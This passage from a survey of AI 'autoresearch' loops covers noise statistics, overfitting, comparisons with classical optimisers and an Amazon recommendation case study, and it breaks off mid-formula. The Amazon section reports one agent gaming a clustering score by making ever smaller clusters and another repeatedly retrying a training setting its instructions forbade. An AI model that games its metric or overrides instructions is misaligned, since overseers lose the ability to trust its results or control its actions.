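Karpathy tested this with changes from a separate, private run on a 12-layer model. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy applied them to a 24-layer model in nanochat, his project for training small chat models. nanochat's *Leaderboard* tracks how long it takes eight H100s to train a model as good as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. The agent's changes cut the record by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A second round of autoresearch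 later cut it to 1.65 hours.

The comparison with GPT-2 uses CORE, a score that combines 22 tests. The agent had optimised bits per byte on a smaller model, so CORE on the larger one was close to a held-out test. But CORE is noisy. When Karpathy trained the previous record-holder seven times with the same command, its scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Three of the seven runs scored below GPT-2's 0.2565.

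Five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.269, compared with 0.257 for the seven earlier runs. If both sets of runs vary equally, the difference is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. The new models also trained on about 8% less data relative to their size.

Some findings may apply only to short runs of small models. Halving the batch size helped in five-minute runs, but Karpathy had earlier sped up training of a 26-layer nanochat model by doubling its batch size. The agent also could not have made the largest recent improvement to nanochat, a switch to a different training dataset, because autoresearch takes its data from the file that the agent may not change. That switch was the main reason nanochat's record training time fell from 2.76 hours in February 2026 to 2.02 hours.

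### How much could be luck?

Suppose that no edit has any effect and that scores differ only by independent random noise. The baseline and N trials then give N + 1 scores in random order. Trial k looks like an improvement only if its score is the best of the first k + 1, and the probability of that is 1/(k + 1). The expected number of apparent improvements is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1) = H(N + 1) − 1,

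where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is a harmonic number. For N = 100, this comes to about 4.2. A night of useless edits would thus produce a log with about four improvements.

Noise alone would produce an expected 4.4 acceptances in 126 trials, far fewer than the 23 changes the agent kept, so it does not explain the logged run. Many of the 23 could still be lucky, because lucky acceptances become more likely after a real gain. After a long series of useless edits, the incumbent's score is unusually lucky and hard to beat. A large real gain replaces it with an ordinary score, which the next useless edit has an even chance of beating. Six large gains spread evenly among 120 useless edits would lead to 17 or 18 lucky acceptances, for a total of 23 or 24. Many real edits make a model worse, which leaves fewer chances for lucky acceptances, but the count alone can't show how many of the 23 changes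 helped.

The size of the gain is better evidence. The best of 127 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, so luck would explain the whole fall of 0.0282 only if identical runs had a standard deviation of about 0.011. Karpathy describes bits per byte as a smooth measure with less noise than CORE, so the true standard deviation is probably much lower. With an illustrative, unmeasured value of 0.001, luck would contribute about 0.0026, or 9% of the gain. With 0.002, it would contribute 18%.

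Even if repeated runs of the same code had a standard deviation of only 0.001, it would be doubtful whether any single change helped. The 23 changes gained 0.0012 each on average, while the difference between two runs of identical code would have a standard deviation of 0.0014. The best result expected by chance improves only slowly as the number of experiments grows. One group ran 910 experiments in about eight hours on 16 processors. With that many experiments, if no change had any effect, the best result would still be expected to lie about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean.

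### New seeds and new data

Noise between runs is one source of error, and the choice of validation text is another. A measured score can be written as

y = μ + d + ε,

where μ is the average score over all the text that matters, d is the deviation caused by this particular validation text, and ε is the noise of a single run. A search that keeps low scores favours code with a low d as well as runs with a low ε.

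Retraining the winner with new seeds gives fresh values of ε. Their average tends towards zero, and its standard deviation after K runs is that of one run divided by √K. New seeds do not change d, because every rerun uses the same text. With 21 million tokens, d may be small, but autoresearch takes them all from one fixed part of the dataset, so every comparison favours code that happens to suit that part. Only a test on fresh held-out text can reveal this error.

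Running each trial four times would halve the noise but leave time for only 25 ideas a night. Requiring each edit to improve the score by a large margin would reject real gains of 0.001 that add up. Searching with single runs and then testing the leading candidates thoroughly takes less computing time.

Jain and Linares (2026) took this approach in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*. Their agent tuned small neural networks that steer a simulated spacecraft to a target by imitating an optimal controller. They first trained a fixed baseline with ten seeds, which missed the target by 4.04 metres on average, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.26 metres. After 57 experiments, they retrained the leading candidates with new seeds and accepted a winner only if its average beat the baseline by at least 2σ. The best single run had missed by 0.094 metres, but a narrower network was more reliable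 over ten new seeds, averaging 0.101 metres, about 15σ better than the baseline.

Reseeding mattered more in another task, where the spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone. Lower scores were better in this task. The network with the best single score, 0.33, averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds. A wider network averaged 0.38 and replaced it.

The 2σ rule compares the winner with the baseline, so it can't confirm the last steps of a search. Once the spacecraft missed by less than 0.26 metres, no further improvement could be as large as one σ, although the final network's own results varied by only 0.007 metres. To find out which edits mattered, Jain and Linares undid them one at a time. In the first task, five of the nine edits clearly helped. The other four seemed useless individually, but undoing all four together raised the error from 0.101 to 0.192 metres.

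### When the proposals narrow

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain from such loops carries over to other tests. The researchers ran a version of autoresearch on four tasks for 300 rounds, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the main proposer. They used one score for the search, then scored the results on "audit" tests of related abilities, which the agent never saw. For comparison, they also tried edits drawn at random, without regard to later results, from the changes the model had suggested in the first round.

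The audit gains in this table are the search gains multiplied by the share that He and colleagues found on the audit tests.

| Task (unit of gain) | Agent, in the search | Agent, audit tests | Random edits, in the search | Random edits, audit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (nats per token) | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.057 |
| Teaching a model to follow instructions (percentage points) | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
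| Training a model on maths problems (percentage points) | 11.7 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Improving a prompt program (percentage points) | 9.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The agent improved the score it was optimising by about twice as much as random edits did. Its lead on the audit tests was small in three tasks and almost zero in the first. The agent's gains during the search were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as its gains on the audit tests.

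Overfitting may not explain the whole shortfall, because the audit tests measure somewhat different abilities from the tests used in the search. For the maths task, the search used primary-school problems, while the audit used science questions and harder mathematics. But this difference can account for only part of the agent's loss, since random edits kept 74% to 81% of their gains on the same audit tests, while the agent kept only 38% to 49%.

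He and colleagues trace much of the rest to the agent's ideas becoming less varied. The edited lines of code stayed as varied as before, but the number of distinct kinds of proposal fell by 50% to 70% over 500 rounds. In the instruction task, they sorted edits into nine kinds. The mix was as varied as about six equally common kinds at round 30, and about three by round 300. Making the model's output more random barely helped.

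Two simple rules worked better. One favoured kinds of change that had been rare, and the other rejected proposals that closely resembled accepted ones. Together they raised the share of the gain that appeared on the audit tests from 44% to 71%, without giving the search any extra score. This is good evidence that the narrowing caused part of the overfitting.

Adding a check against the audit tests every ten rounds, and returning to an earlier version when the gap grew too large, raised the share to 79%. Because the search now used the audit tests, He and colleagues also ran "blind" tests that no part of the system had read. On these, the share was 74%, compared with 41% for the plain loop. The additions reduced the gain in the search by less than 2%.

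### Specialists with a shared history

Another way to keep proposals varied is to give several agents different jobs. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) assigned each agent one aspect of training, such as architecture, data or the learning schedule. All the agents could read a shared record of earlier trials, including failures. The agents worked on three tasks. The first was Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes, in ten minutes on eight H100s. The second was to raise the CORE score of a 12-layer nanochat model, and the third was to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy as fast as possible.

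| Task | Start | Best result | Trials | Improvements | Improvements expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf, bits per byte (lower) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 | 36 | 6.4 |
| nanochat, CORE (higher) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Image classifier, seconds (lower) | 26.36 | 25.15 | 97 | 4 | 4.2 |

The last column applies the harmonic formula to all trials, although some crashed or broke a limit. In two of the tasks, the number of improvements is about what useless edits would produce, so any evidence of real progress has to come from the size of the improvements. That evidence is strong for nanochat, where CORE rose by 0.063, about 12 times the standard deviation of Karpathy's seven identical runs, though those runs used a larger model. The last step, from 0.2241 to 0.2244, is far too small to distinguish from noise.

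The nanochat gain began when an agent found that the model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, were using a slow routine. The agent changed the layers' design so that all 12 could use a faster one. Later proposals filled the spare time with training on more data, raising the setting for the amount of data from 12 to 130. A faster routine could hardly save enough time to train on about ten times as much data, so much of the gain probably came from time that the starting program had left unused.

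Ning and colleagues compared four versions of the Parameter Golf search, with 200 trials each, to see what the roles and the shared record contributed. They measured the variety of proposals by grouping similar ones and calculating how many equally common groups would give the same variety.

| Version | Best bits per byte | Improvements | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with shared history | 1.0731 | 16 | 135 |
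| Ten identical agents with shared history | 1.0745 | 10 | 41 |
| One general agent | 1.0754 | 14 | 62 |
| Ten specialists without shared history | 1.0774 | 3 | 122 |

The specialists without a shared history proposed almost as many different ideas as those with one, but they did worst. They exceeded the time limit for evaluation in 61.5% of trials, compared with 19.0% for specialists with a shared history. Variety therefore helps little if the agents don't know what has already failed. Each version ran only once, so the smaller differences in score may be luck. Ning and colleagues add that their agents combined and adapted known techniques and invented nothing as new as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

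### Twelve weeks at Amazon

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 experiments run over twelve weeks in Amazon's book recommendation service. One system placed books in a mathematical space so that books bought by the same customers lay close together. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several processors and cost hundreds of dollars. The score, Recall@6, was the share of cases in which the six books nearest to a customer's purchase included the customer's next purchase.

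Four engineer-weeks of manual work had brought Recall@6 to 3.79%. An agent that could change only settings and architecture reached 3.73%, and one that could rewrite the whole training script reached 4.17%. The team then added an agent that repaired the script before each run, and Recall@6 rose to 5.48%. In its first deployment, this agent fixed 14 bugs, one of which would have left seven of eight processors idle for more than ten hours.

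Another agent suggested a new direction when five rounds had brought little progress. Its most useful suggestion was to describe each book using the other books that customers bought with it. The score eventually reached 6.90%. The team added these agents one after another while the search continued, so the extra rounds may explain part of the later gains.

The 6.90% also overstates the result. Chandran and colleagues tested the winning model on purchases from 11 different dates, and it averaged 6.18%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. That average is 1.63 times the manually tuned model's score, rather than the 1.82 times implied by 6.90%. The model scored 6.90% on the date used in the search, which appears to have been its best of the 11, as one would expect after repeated selection on the same data. That date may also have been easier than the others, in which case the manually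 tuned model would have scored lower on them too.

A second system grouped books into clusters and smaller subclusters. The score measured how similar the books in each cluster were, and each experiment took under an hour on one processor. The score rose from 0.348 to 0.735 over 15 runs, but the agent also found that it could game the score by making more and smaller clusters. This raises the score automatically, until the deepest clusters contain a single book and are useless for browsing. The team restricted the number of levels and added measures of genre and cluster size. None of the 15 runs met all three criteria at once, so the team decided to fix the problem outside the model.

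Keeping a record did not always stop the agents from repeating mistakes. The instructions for the clustering system included a warning that 100 passes through the training data caused overfitting and should not be tried again. The agent tried it again at least six times, reasoning that circumstances had changed.

One of the agent's most useful ideas did not raise the score, Recall@6. The purchase data covered only about 17% of the books in the catalogue, and the manually tuned system left out the rest. During an experiment on something else, the agent noticed the gap and, without being asked, added a way to place the missing books using their text. It could notice the gap only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

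All of Amazon's results come from past purchases. Online trials had begun, but Chandran and colleagues had not yet shown that customers responded better to the new recommendations. *RecEvolve* (2026) describes a similar loop on another large recommendation system, where some candidates did improve results in live traffic.

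## Language models compared with classical optimisers

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software was tuning neural networks long before autoresearch, using the same loop of choosing settings, training a model and comparing scores. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that some critics thought Karpathy had only rediscovered part of AutoML. Karpathy replied that neural architecture search, an AutoML method for designing networks, was "totally useless by comparison", because an agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. Researchers can test his claim by changing only the proposer and keeping the evaluator and budget fixed.

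### Three classical methods

Random search draws each candidate independently from the allowed ranges and keeps the best. It ignores all feedback, so it serves as a minimum standard for other methods.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) divides past trials into a small group with the best scores and a larger group with the rest. It estimates how common each value is in each group and proposes values that are much more common among the best. If learning rates near 0.03 make up 40% of the good trials but only 10% of the others, TPE will propose more rates near 0.03.

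CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud:

x = m + σz, with z drawn from N(0, C).

Here m is the centre of the cloud, σ is the overall step size, and C is a matrix that describes which settings should change together. After each batch of trials, CMA-ES moves the centre towards the best candidates and stretches the cloud in the directions that led to improvement. If larger models need lower learning rates, C can represent that relationship, whereas TPE in its usual form treats each setting separately.

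### Fourteen settings and 24 hours

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on autoresearch. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as a network's depth or learning rate. A script found 14 of them in the training program, and the researchers chose a range for each. Every method had 24 hours of training time, divided into five-minute runs. This limit did not include the time language models took to reply. The researchers repeated each search with three seeds.

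Besides the three classical methods above, the comparison included SMAC, which predicts scores with many decision trees. Two versions of LLAMBO used a language model to predict the scores of candidates. One agent could only choose values for the 14 settings, while another could rewrite the training code. The last method, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model. Most runs used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, and some used Claude Opus 4.6.

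All methods started from a score of about 0.991 bits per byte, and lower is better.

| Method | Could change | Best score (mean ± standard deviation) | Runs out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | training code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
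| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen3.5-27B | training code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original design | 14 settings | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later version | 14 settings | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Settings-only agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

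Within the fixed set of 14 settings, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES all beat every method that relied on a language model alone. Letting the agent edit code narrowed the gap. With Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent finished 0.0002 behind TPE on average, about a tenth of TPE's standard deviation. Three runs of each are too few to tell which is better.

Many runs failed because the proposed network did not fit in the processor's memory. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding these failures mattered more than trying varied settings. TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid settings that led to them, while LLAMBO failed about as often as random search even though its model was given the earlier failures.

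The failures wasted little time, however, because each ended within 30 seconds. The later version of LLAMBO made 629 attempts and still completed about 245 full runs, compared with about 282 for TPE. Its high failure rate is therefore a weak explanation for its poor score, but it does suggest that LLAMBO learned little from feedback. The settings-only agent almost never ran out of memory but still came last. Its successive proposals were only a tenth as far apart as those of CMA-ES, so it stayed close to the starting settings.

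The test was also harder for the agents than ordinary use. They replied to a single prompt each time and had no tools for analysing results, and the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Karpathy's logged run lowered the score by 2.8%, compared with 1.4% for TPE in this test, although that run used a different processor and began with changes from an earlier run. Some of its gains came from changes outside the 14 settings, such as a new way of encoding token positions, which TPE could not have made because it tunes only the settings someone has listed for it.

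### Centaur

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes a candidate for every trial. On about 30% of trials, a language model receives that proposal along with the mean, step size and covariance matrix of CMA-ES's sampling distribution, the five best configurations and the last 20 results. The model can replace the proposal, and nearly always does. CMA-ES updates its distribution after every trial, including those where the model replaced the proposal.

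In one example of what the model can add, it overrode CMA-ES's proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 with 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. It also switched the network to a kind of attention restricted to nearby text, which needs less memory. These changes produced a new best score for that run.

Centaur with Opus 4.6 beat TPE by 0.0029, a little over twice the standard error of the difference. With Qwen3.5-27B the lead was 0.0005, which could easily be due to chance. A model with only 0.8 billion parameters did almost as well (0.9766), although it was nearly useless at editing code.

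It is less clear that the model's knowledge caused the gains. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the language model made 32% of the proposals and 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no more likely than those of CMA-ES to improve on the best score. Part of the benefit may come from occasionally returning to configurations near the best ones, which a simple program could also do. None of the nine methods tests that explanation. Giving the model too much control was harmful. When Qwen3.5-27B made 80% of the proposals, the score worsened to 0.9902.

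Centaur did much worse in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with Ax, Meta's software for Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the score μ at each untested point and the uncertainty σ of that prediction. It then picks a point with a high predicted score or high uncertainty, for example the one with the highest μ + κσ, where κ sets how strongly the search favours uncertainty. Centaur finished behind Ax on all 11 problems where Brunzema and colleagues tested both. They suspect that Centaur's warm-up phase, during which CMA-ES works alone, delays the language model's help for too long.

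### Fifty trials on unknown functions

Language models have an advantage in autoresearch because it is a familiar kind of task. Redko and colleagues removed that advantage by giving models only the allowed ranges and the results of their earlier guesses. Each method had 50 trials per problem. The table averages the results of three models: gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Coverage is the share of the search space that a method explored.

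| Problems | Language model wins | CMA-ES wins | Coverage, language model | Coverage, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented functions with many minima | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
| 100 problems based on physical systems | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
| 48 standard test functions, two variables | 26 | 22 | 26% | 37% |
| 48 standard test functions, five variables | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

Redko and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' greedy behaviour. The models usually moved in a fairly straight line from one good point to the next. On the invented functions, many minima were good enough, so heading for the nearest one worked well while CMA-ES was still exploring. The physical problems had isolated optima, which a search confined to a small area easily misses. The five-variable results changed little when the researchers raised the budget to 75 and 100 trials.

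A further experiment tested for greedy search directly by giving each model ten random points with their scores and asking it to continue. The model's next proposal was always closer to the best of the ten than to any other, even when instructed to act as a Bayesian optimiser, which would also examine unexplored areas.

Putting the model inside a tree search made it explore too much instead of too little. The combination explored 96% of the space on the physical problems, but spent so many trials exploring that it rarely refined what it found. The model without tree search did better on 54 problems, and the combination did better on 46. Redko and colleagues attribute this partly to the settings they chose for the tree search.

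Greedy search does not explain every case in which a language model loses to a classical optimiser. *Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?* reports a test on a shifted ellipsoid, a smooth bowl with a single minimum, where heading downhill is the right strategy. The language model beat random search but lost clearly to TPE. A combination of the two had the best average, though its results varied widely over five runs. In *Searching with Intuition*, a thesis on optimising pieces of text, Kaashoek (2025) similarly found that models sometimes failed even where greedy search is provably optimal, because they could not work out which small change would raise the score.

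### Kernels in rare languages and sizes

Redko and colleagues also asked models to write kernels for graphics processors in CUDA, Nvidia's widely used language, or in TVM IR, a much rarer notation. An agent revised each kernel for up to five rounds, using error messages and timings. On one set of harder problems with small inputs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share of correct kernels rose from 35% to 56% in CUDA but fell from 77% to 49% in TVM IR.

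The TVM IR kernels started ahead because the model received a correct TVM IR program and only had to make it faster, whereas for CUDA it had to translate a program from another language. Because the tasks differ, the comparison can't prove that rarity caused the decline. The decline also reflects the quality of later proposals more than the best result of the search, since a strict acceptance rule would have kept the earlier correct kernels.

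The agent also had difficulty with unusual input sizes. The researchers compared it with MetaSchedule, a classical program that makes random variants of a kernel, predicts which will be fast and times the most promising. At the benchmark's normal sizes, the two performed about equally well. On smaller inputs, such as matrices with a few hundred rows or fewer instead of thousands, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

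A kernel divides its work into blocks, and the best block size depends on the input. The language models seemed to rely on standard choices whatever the input size. In matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels, and telling the models to pay attention to the input size made no difference. Kernels with such generic choices were up to 1.76 times slower than those with the best settings. When Redko and colleagues fixed the code and let TPE choose the numbers, it tried a wider range of values than the language models did and found faster kernels.

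### When plain hill climbing is enough

Li tested whether a cleverer acceptance rule could remedy any greediness in language models. Agents using Claude Opus 4.6 tuned 12 settings of XGBoost, a program that makes predictions from tables of data, to predict which people have high incomes. The score was AUC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner.

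| Method | AUC | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.9317 | 50 |
| Agent, hill climbing | 0.9314 | about 13 |
| Agent, simulated annealing | 0.9313 | about 28 |
| Three agents in parallel | 0.9313 | about 33 |
| Language model that saw only past scores | 0.9303 | 11 |
| TPE | 0.9301 | 50 |
| Random search | 0.9299 | 50 |

Simulated annealing and parallel agents needed two to two and a half times as many evaluations as hill climbing and brought no gain. Li attributes this to the agent's proposals all falling in one region of conventional settings. Simulated annealing helps a search cross from one peak to another, so it cannot help if the proposer never leaves the first peak. Most of the improvement came from the first proposal. CMA-ES found a good configuration that no agent tried, with deeper trees and unusual penalties.

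The agent's first good guess depended partly on reading the diagnostics. About three quarters of the people in the data belonged to one income group, and the agent noticed the imbalance and adjusted for it, while the model that saw only past scores did not.

This is weak evidence for any ranking. Li ran each version of the agent three times and estimates that differences below about 0.005 could be noise, but the results in the table all fall within 0.0018 of each other. On a second task, writing rules to diagnose breast cancer, hill climbing averaged 95.9% accuracy and simulated annealing 94.1%, a difference of about two of the 114 test patients. The results support starting with the simplest search rule, but they don't show that language models beat TPE.

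The starting configuration also affects the comparison. Li's agents began with settings that already scored 0.9297, almost as high as random search reached after 50 trials. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) found that, on tabular data, a language model's apparent efficiency came from the default configuration it started with. The model's proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points during the search and nothing measurable on held-out data. Classical search from the same default matched the model within a few evaluations and then surpassed it.

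### Local refinement as a strength

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models on eight tasks, including planning routes, writing prompts, finding equations and packing bins. Each model used the same population search procedure, with 30 generations of ten candidates. The best optimisers made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the search space, while weaker ones jumped between distant ideas and then stalled. The average novelty of a model's proposals did not predict its final score.

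A model's skill at solving the task without search helped predict its final score, but models with similar skill often had very different final scores. Zhang and colleagues found that this skill and the average size of a model's changes together accounted for 20% of the variation in final score. Adding how often a candidate beat the solutions it was based on raised the figure to 37%. Part of this increase is close to circular, since a search that improves often will usually finish with a higher score.

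A second experiment partly avoids that problem. The researchers paired models that had similar skill at the task but differed in how reliably they refined solutions, then had the weaker refiner produce a growing share of the candidates. Results worsened steadily in route planning and bin packing, and less consistently in prompt writing. The weaker refiner may have differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of refinement.

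Zhang and colleagues praise much the same behaviour that Redko and colleagues criticise, which is staying close to the best solution found so far. This works well if the starting region is good and the model can tell which small changes are likely to help. A model has neither advantage on an unfamiliar function with an isolated optimum. Both results make sense if performance depends on how well the model's knowledge from training fits the task.

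### Changing what the model knows

The best evidence for this explanation comes from experiments that change the information given to the agent but keep the problem the same. Chen and colleagues tested an agent on six real tasks. It scored 0.465 on average when the names of the tasks and their settings were hidden, and 0.595 when they were shown. Adding expert advice lowered the average slightly, to 0.569, because it helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

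Another test used functions with 12 variables, of which only four mattered. Telling the agent which four they were and how the function behaved around them raised its score from 0.685 to 0.872. Naming the wrong four gave a score of 0.682, about the same as giving no hint.

Brunzema and colleagues tested both situations with Claude Opus 4.8. They first had to disguise well-known test functions, because models could otherwise name the answer at once. On the disguised functions, a version of LLAMBO that asked the model directly for the next candidate sometimes did worse than random sampling. On simulated chemical reactions with a written description, it started well and then stalled. On the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, it finished 39 points short of the best possible yield, while Ax, which started without any chemical knowledge, finished 7 points short. Sara, an agent that could consult a Bayesian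 optimiser and overrule it, finished 0.3 points short. Sara used the description to decide where to begin and the optimiser to help refine the result.

A model with good tools can also make up for weak prior knowledge by analysing results as they come in. The table compares Chen and colleagues' scores for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with and without a coding workspace, to those of the best classical method. Higher scores are better.

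| Problems | Model names the next candidate | Agent with workspace | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test functions | 0.460 | 0.661 | 0.592 |
| Tuning machine-learning models | 0.519 | 0.554 | 0.432 |
| Database settings | 0.388 | 0.525 | 0.660 |
| Chip layout | 0.465 | 0.544 | 0.527 |
| Molecular design | 0.565 | 0.840 | 0.127 |

Without a workspace, the model beat the classical methods only at tuning machine-learning models and designing molecules, which its training data probably covered extensively. When it had a workspace, it did worse than them only on databases. In one chip layout task, the agent fitted a simple formula to earlier results and used it to design the next layout, raising the score from 0.551 to 0.664 within four evaluations. Giving agents a ready-made Bayesian optimiser did not improve their average performance, although it did in Brunzema and colleagues'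 tests.

The scoring favours a quick start, because 70% of it depends on the average quality of the best solution throughout the search. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, an agent began each search and TuRBO, a Bayesian optimiser that concentrates on a region around the best point, finished it. This combination scored 0.570, about the same as using the agent throughout (0.569) and well above TuRBO alone (0.475). Once the agent had found a good region, a classical program could finish the search as well as the agent could.

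Prior knowledge matters most when the budget is very small. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) allowed only five changes to the settings of each of 30 published machine-learning projects. On a scale where 0 is the starting result and 1 is the published one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407, GPT-5.5 scored 0.305 and TPE scored −0.113. But TPE usually begins with random trials, ten by default in a popular version, so five trials give it almost nothing to learn from. The benchmark also counts the last result instead of the best one, which penalises any method that is still exploring. Feedback still mattered to the agents, which did worse when they were not shown intermediate results.

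### Which models were tested

Several of these studies used models too old or too small to show what current ones can do. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and some with only a few billion parameters. They did not compare them with a classical method. Ferreira and colleagues used Opus 4.6 only for code editing and Centaur, so the poor results for language models within the 14 settings come from much smaller models.

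DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model that Redko and colleagues tested, later came last of seven in a five-task challenge by Chen and colleagues, in which every model had a workspace. It averaged 0.368, compared with 0.493 for a standard Bayesian optimiser and 0.591 for GPT-6 Astra. It trailed both by more on the challenge's test function, where it scored 0.159, the optimiser 0.572 and Astra 0.664. Some of the losses that Redko and colleagues found may therefore reflect weak models and a lack of tools.

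Astra was the only model to beat the Bayesian optimiser on all five tasks, though its margin on chip layout was small (0.534 to 0.531). Three of the seven models averaged less than the optimiser. Price did not predict performance well, since the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 0.584, almost as much as Astra.

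## Systems software: simulators and benchmarks as evaluators

Schedulers, load balancers and parsers run constantly in the background, so engineers mostly want to make them faster or cheaper. The software also has to keep doing its job. A load balancer that drops half its requests will finish sooner, which makes speed alone a poor objective function. The usual remedy is to treat correctness as a constraint:

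minimise c(x), subject to gᵢ(x) = pass for every check i.

Here x is a program, c(x) is its running time or cost, and each gᵢ is a test. The acceptance rule rejects a program that fails any test, however fast it is.

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues at UC Berkeley, 2025) argues that systems software problems suit language model agents particularly well, because a simulator or benchmark can score each program with few resources. The paper applies these agents to 11 problems, mainly using OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

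### Renting spare cloud capacity

Cloud companies rent out idle machines, called spot instances, for 60% to 90% less than the normal price, but can reclaim them at any moment. Each move to a new machine adds set-up time. The task was to write a policy that finishes a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible. At each step, the policy can use a spot instance, use an on-demand machine at full price, or wait.

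The baseline was Uniform Progress, a policy from an award-winning 2024 paper. It compares the work done so far with

expected progress = elapsed time × (job length / time allowed).

Under this policy, a 40-hour job with 80 hours allowed should have completed 10 hours of work after 20 hours. If it has done less, the policy uses any available spot instance, or a full-price instance if there is none. This works badly when spot instances are short-lived. If set-up takes 12 minutes and an instance lasts 15, the user pays for 15 minutes and gets three minutes of work.

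The evaluator was the 2024 paper's simulator, which replays traces, or records of when spot instances were available. It ruled out any policy that missed a deadline. OpenEvolve started from a simple greedy policy and received feedback on 30% of the traces. The policy it found tracks recent availability and, while there is time to spare, skips spot instances that look unreliable. When time runs short, it switches to on-demand machines until it has rebuilt a safety margin.

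This policy saved an average of 7% more than Uniform Progress, and up to 16.7% more on individual traces. The search ran for 400 iterations, took five hours and cost less than $20. Cheng and colleagues calculated the final figures on the full set of traces, which apparently included those used for feedback, so the test was not fully held out.

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a December follow-up, suggests that such a gain is far from guaranteed. It tested three search systems with two newer models, running each combination three times for 100 iterations. The table gives the average cost of the resulting policies, where lower is better. Uniform Progress scored 101.7.

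| Search system | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 112.7 | 107.4 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 107.2 | 105.0 |
| GEPA | 99.1 | 95.7 |

Only GEPA, which makes particular use of feedback on individual traces, beat the human design. The better of its two averages was 6% below the cost of Uniform Progress. OpenEvolve, which had produced the 7% gain in October, now averaged 6% to 11% above the cost of Uniform Progress. It had a quarter as many iterations this time and used different models, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that one successful run is weak evidence of how the next will do.

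### Spreading experts over processors

The second problem concerns mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Companies spread the experts over several graphics processors (GPUs). Some experts are used much more than others, so the software copies the busiest ones and rearranges them as demand changes.

The evaluator measured how evenly an arrangement spread the work and how long the program took to find it. The first measure, the balance factor, is the average load per GPU divided by the load on the busiest one, so 1 is perfect. A 168-line simulator calculated it from traces based on two datasets of chat conversations and maths problems.

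The starting program, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, sorts the experts by load and places them one at a time on the least busy GPU with room. This took 540 milliseconds and gave a balance factor of 0.66. An unpublished program from a leading AI lab reached the same balance in 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve's program took 3.7 milliseconds, about a fifth as long. The search took around five hours and cost less than $10.

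Most of the speed came from a zigzag rule that replaces the one-at-a-time placement. With P GPUs numbered from 0, the expert at position i in the sorted list, also counting from 0, goes to

GPU = o if b is even, or P − 1 − o if b is odd,

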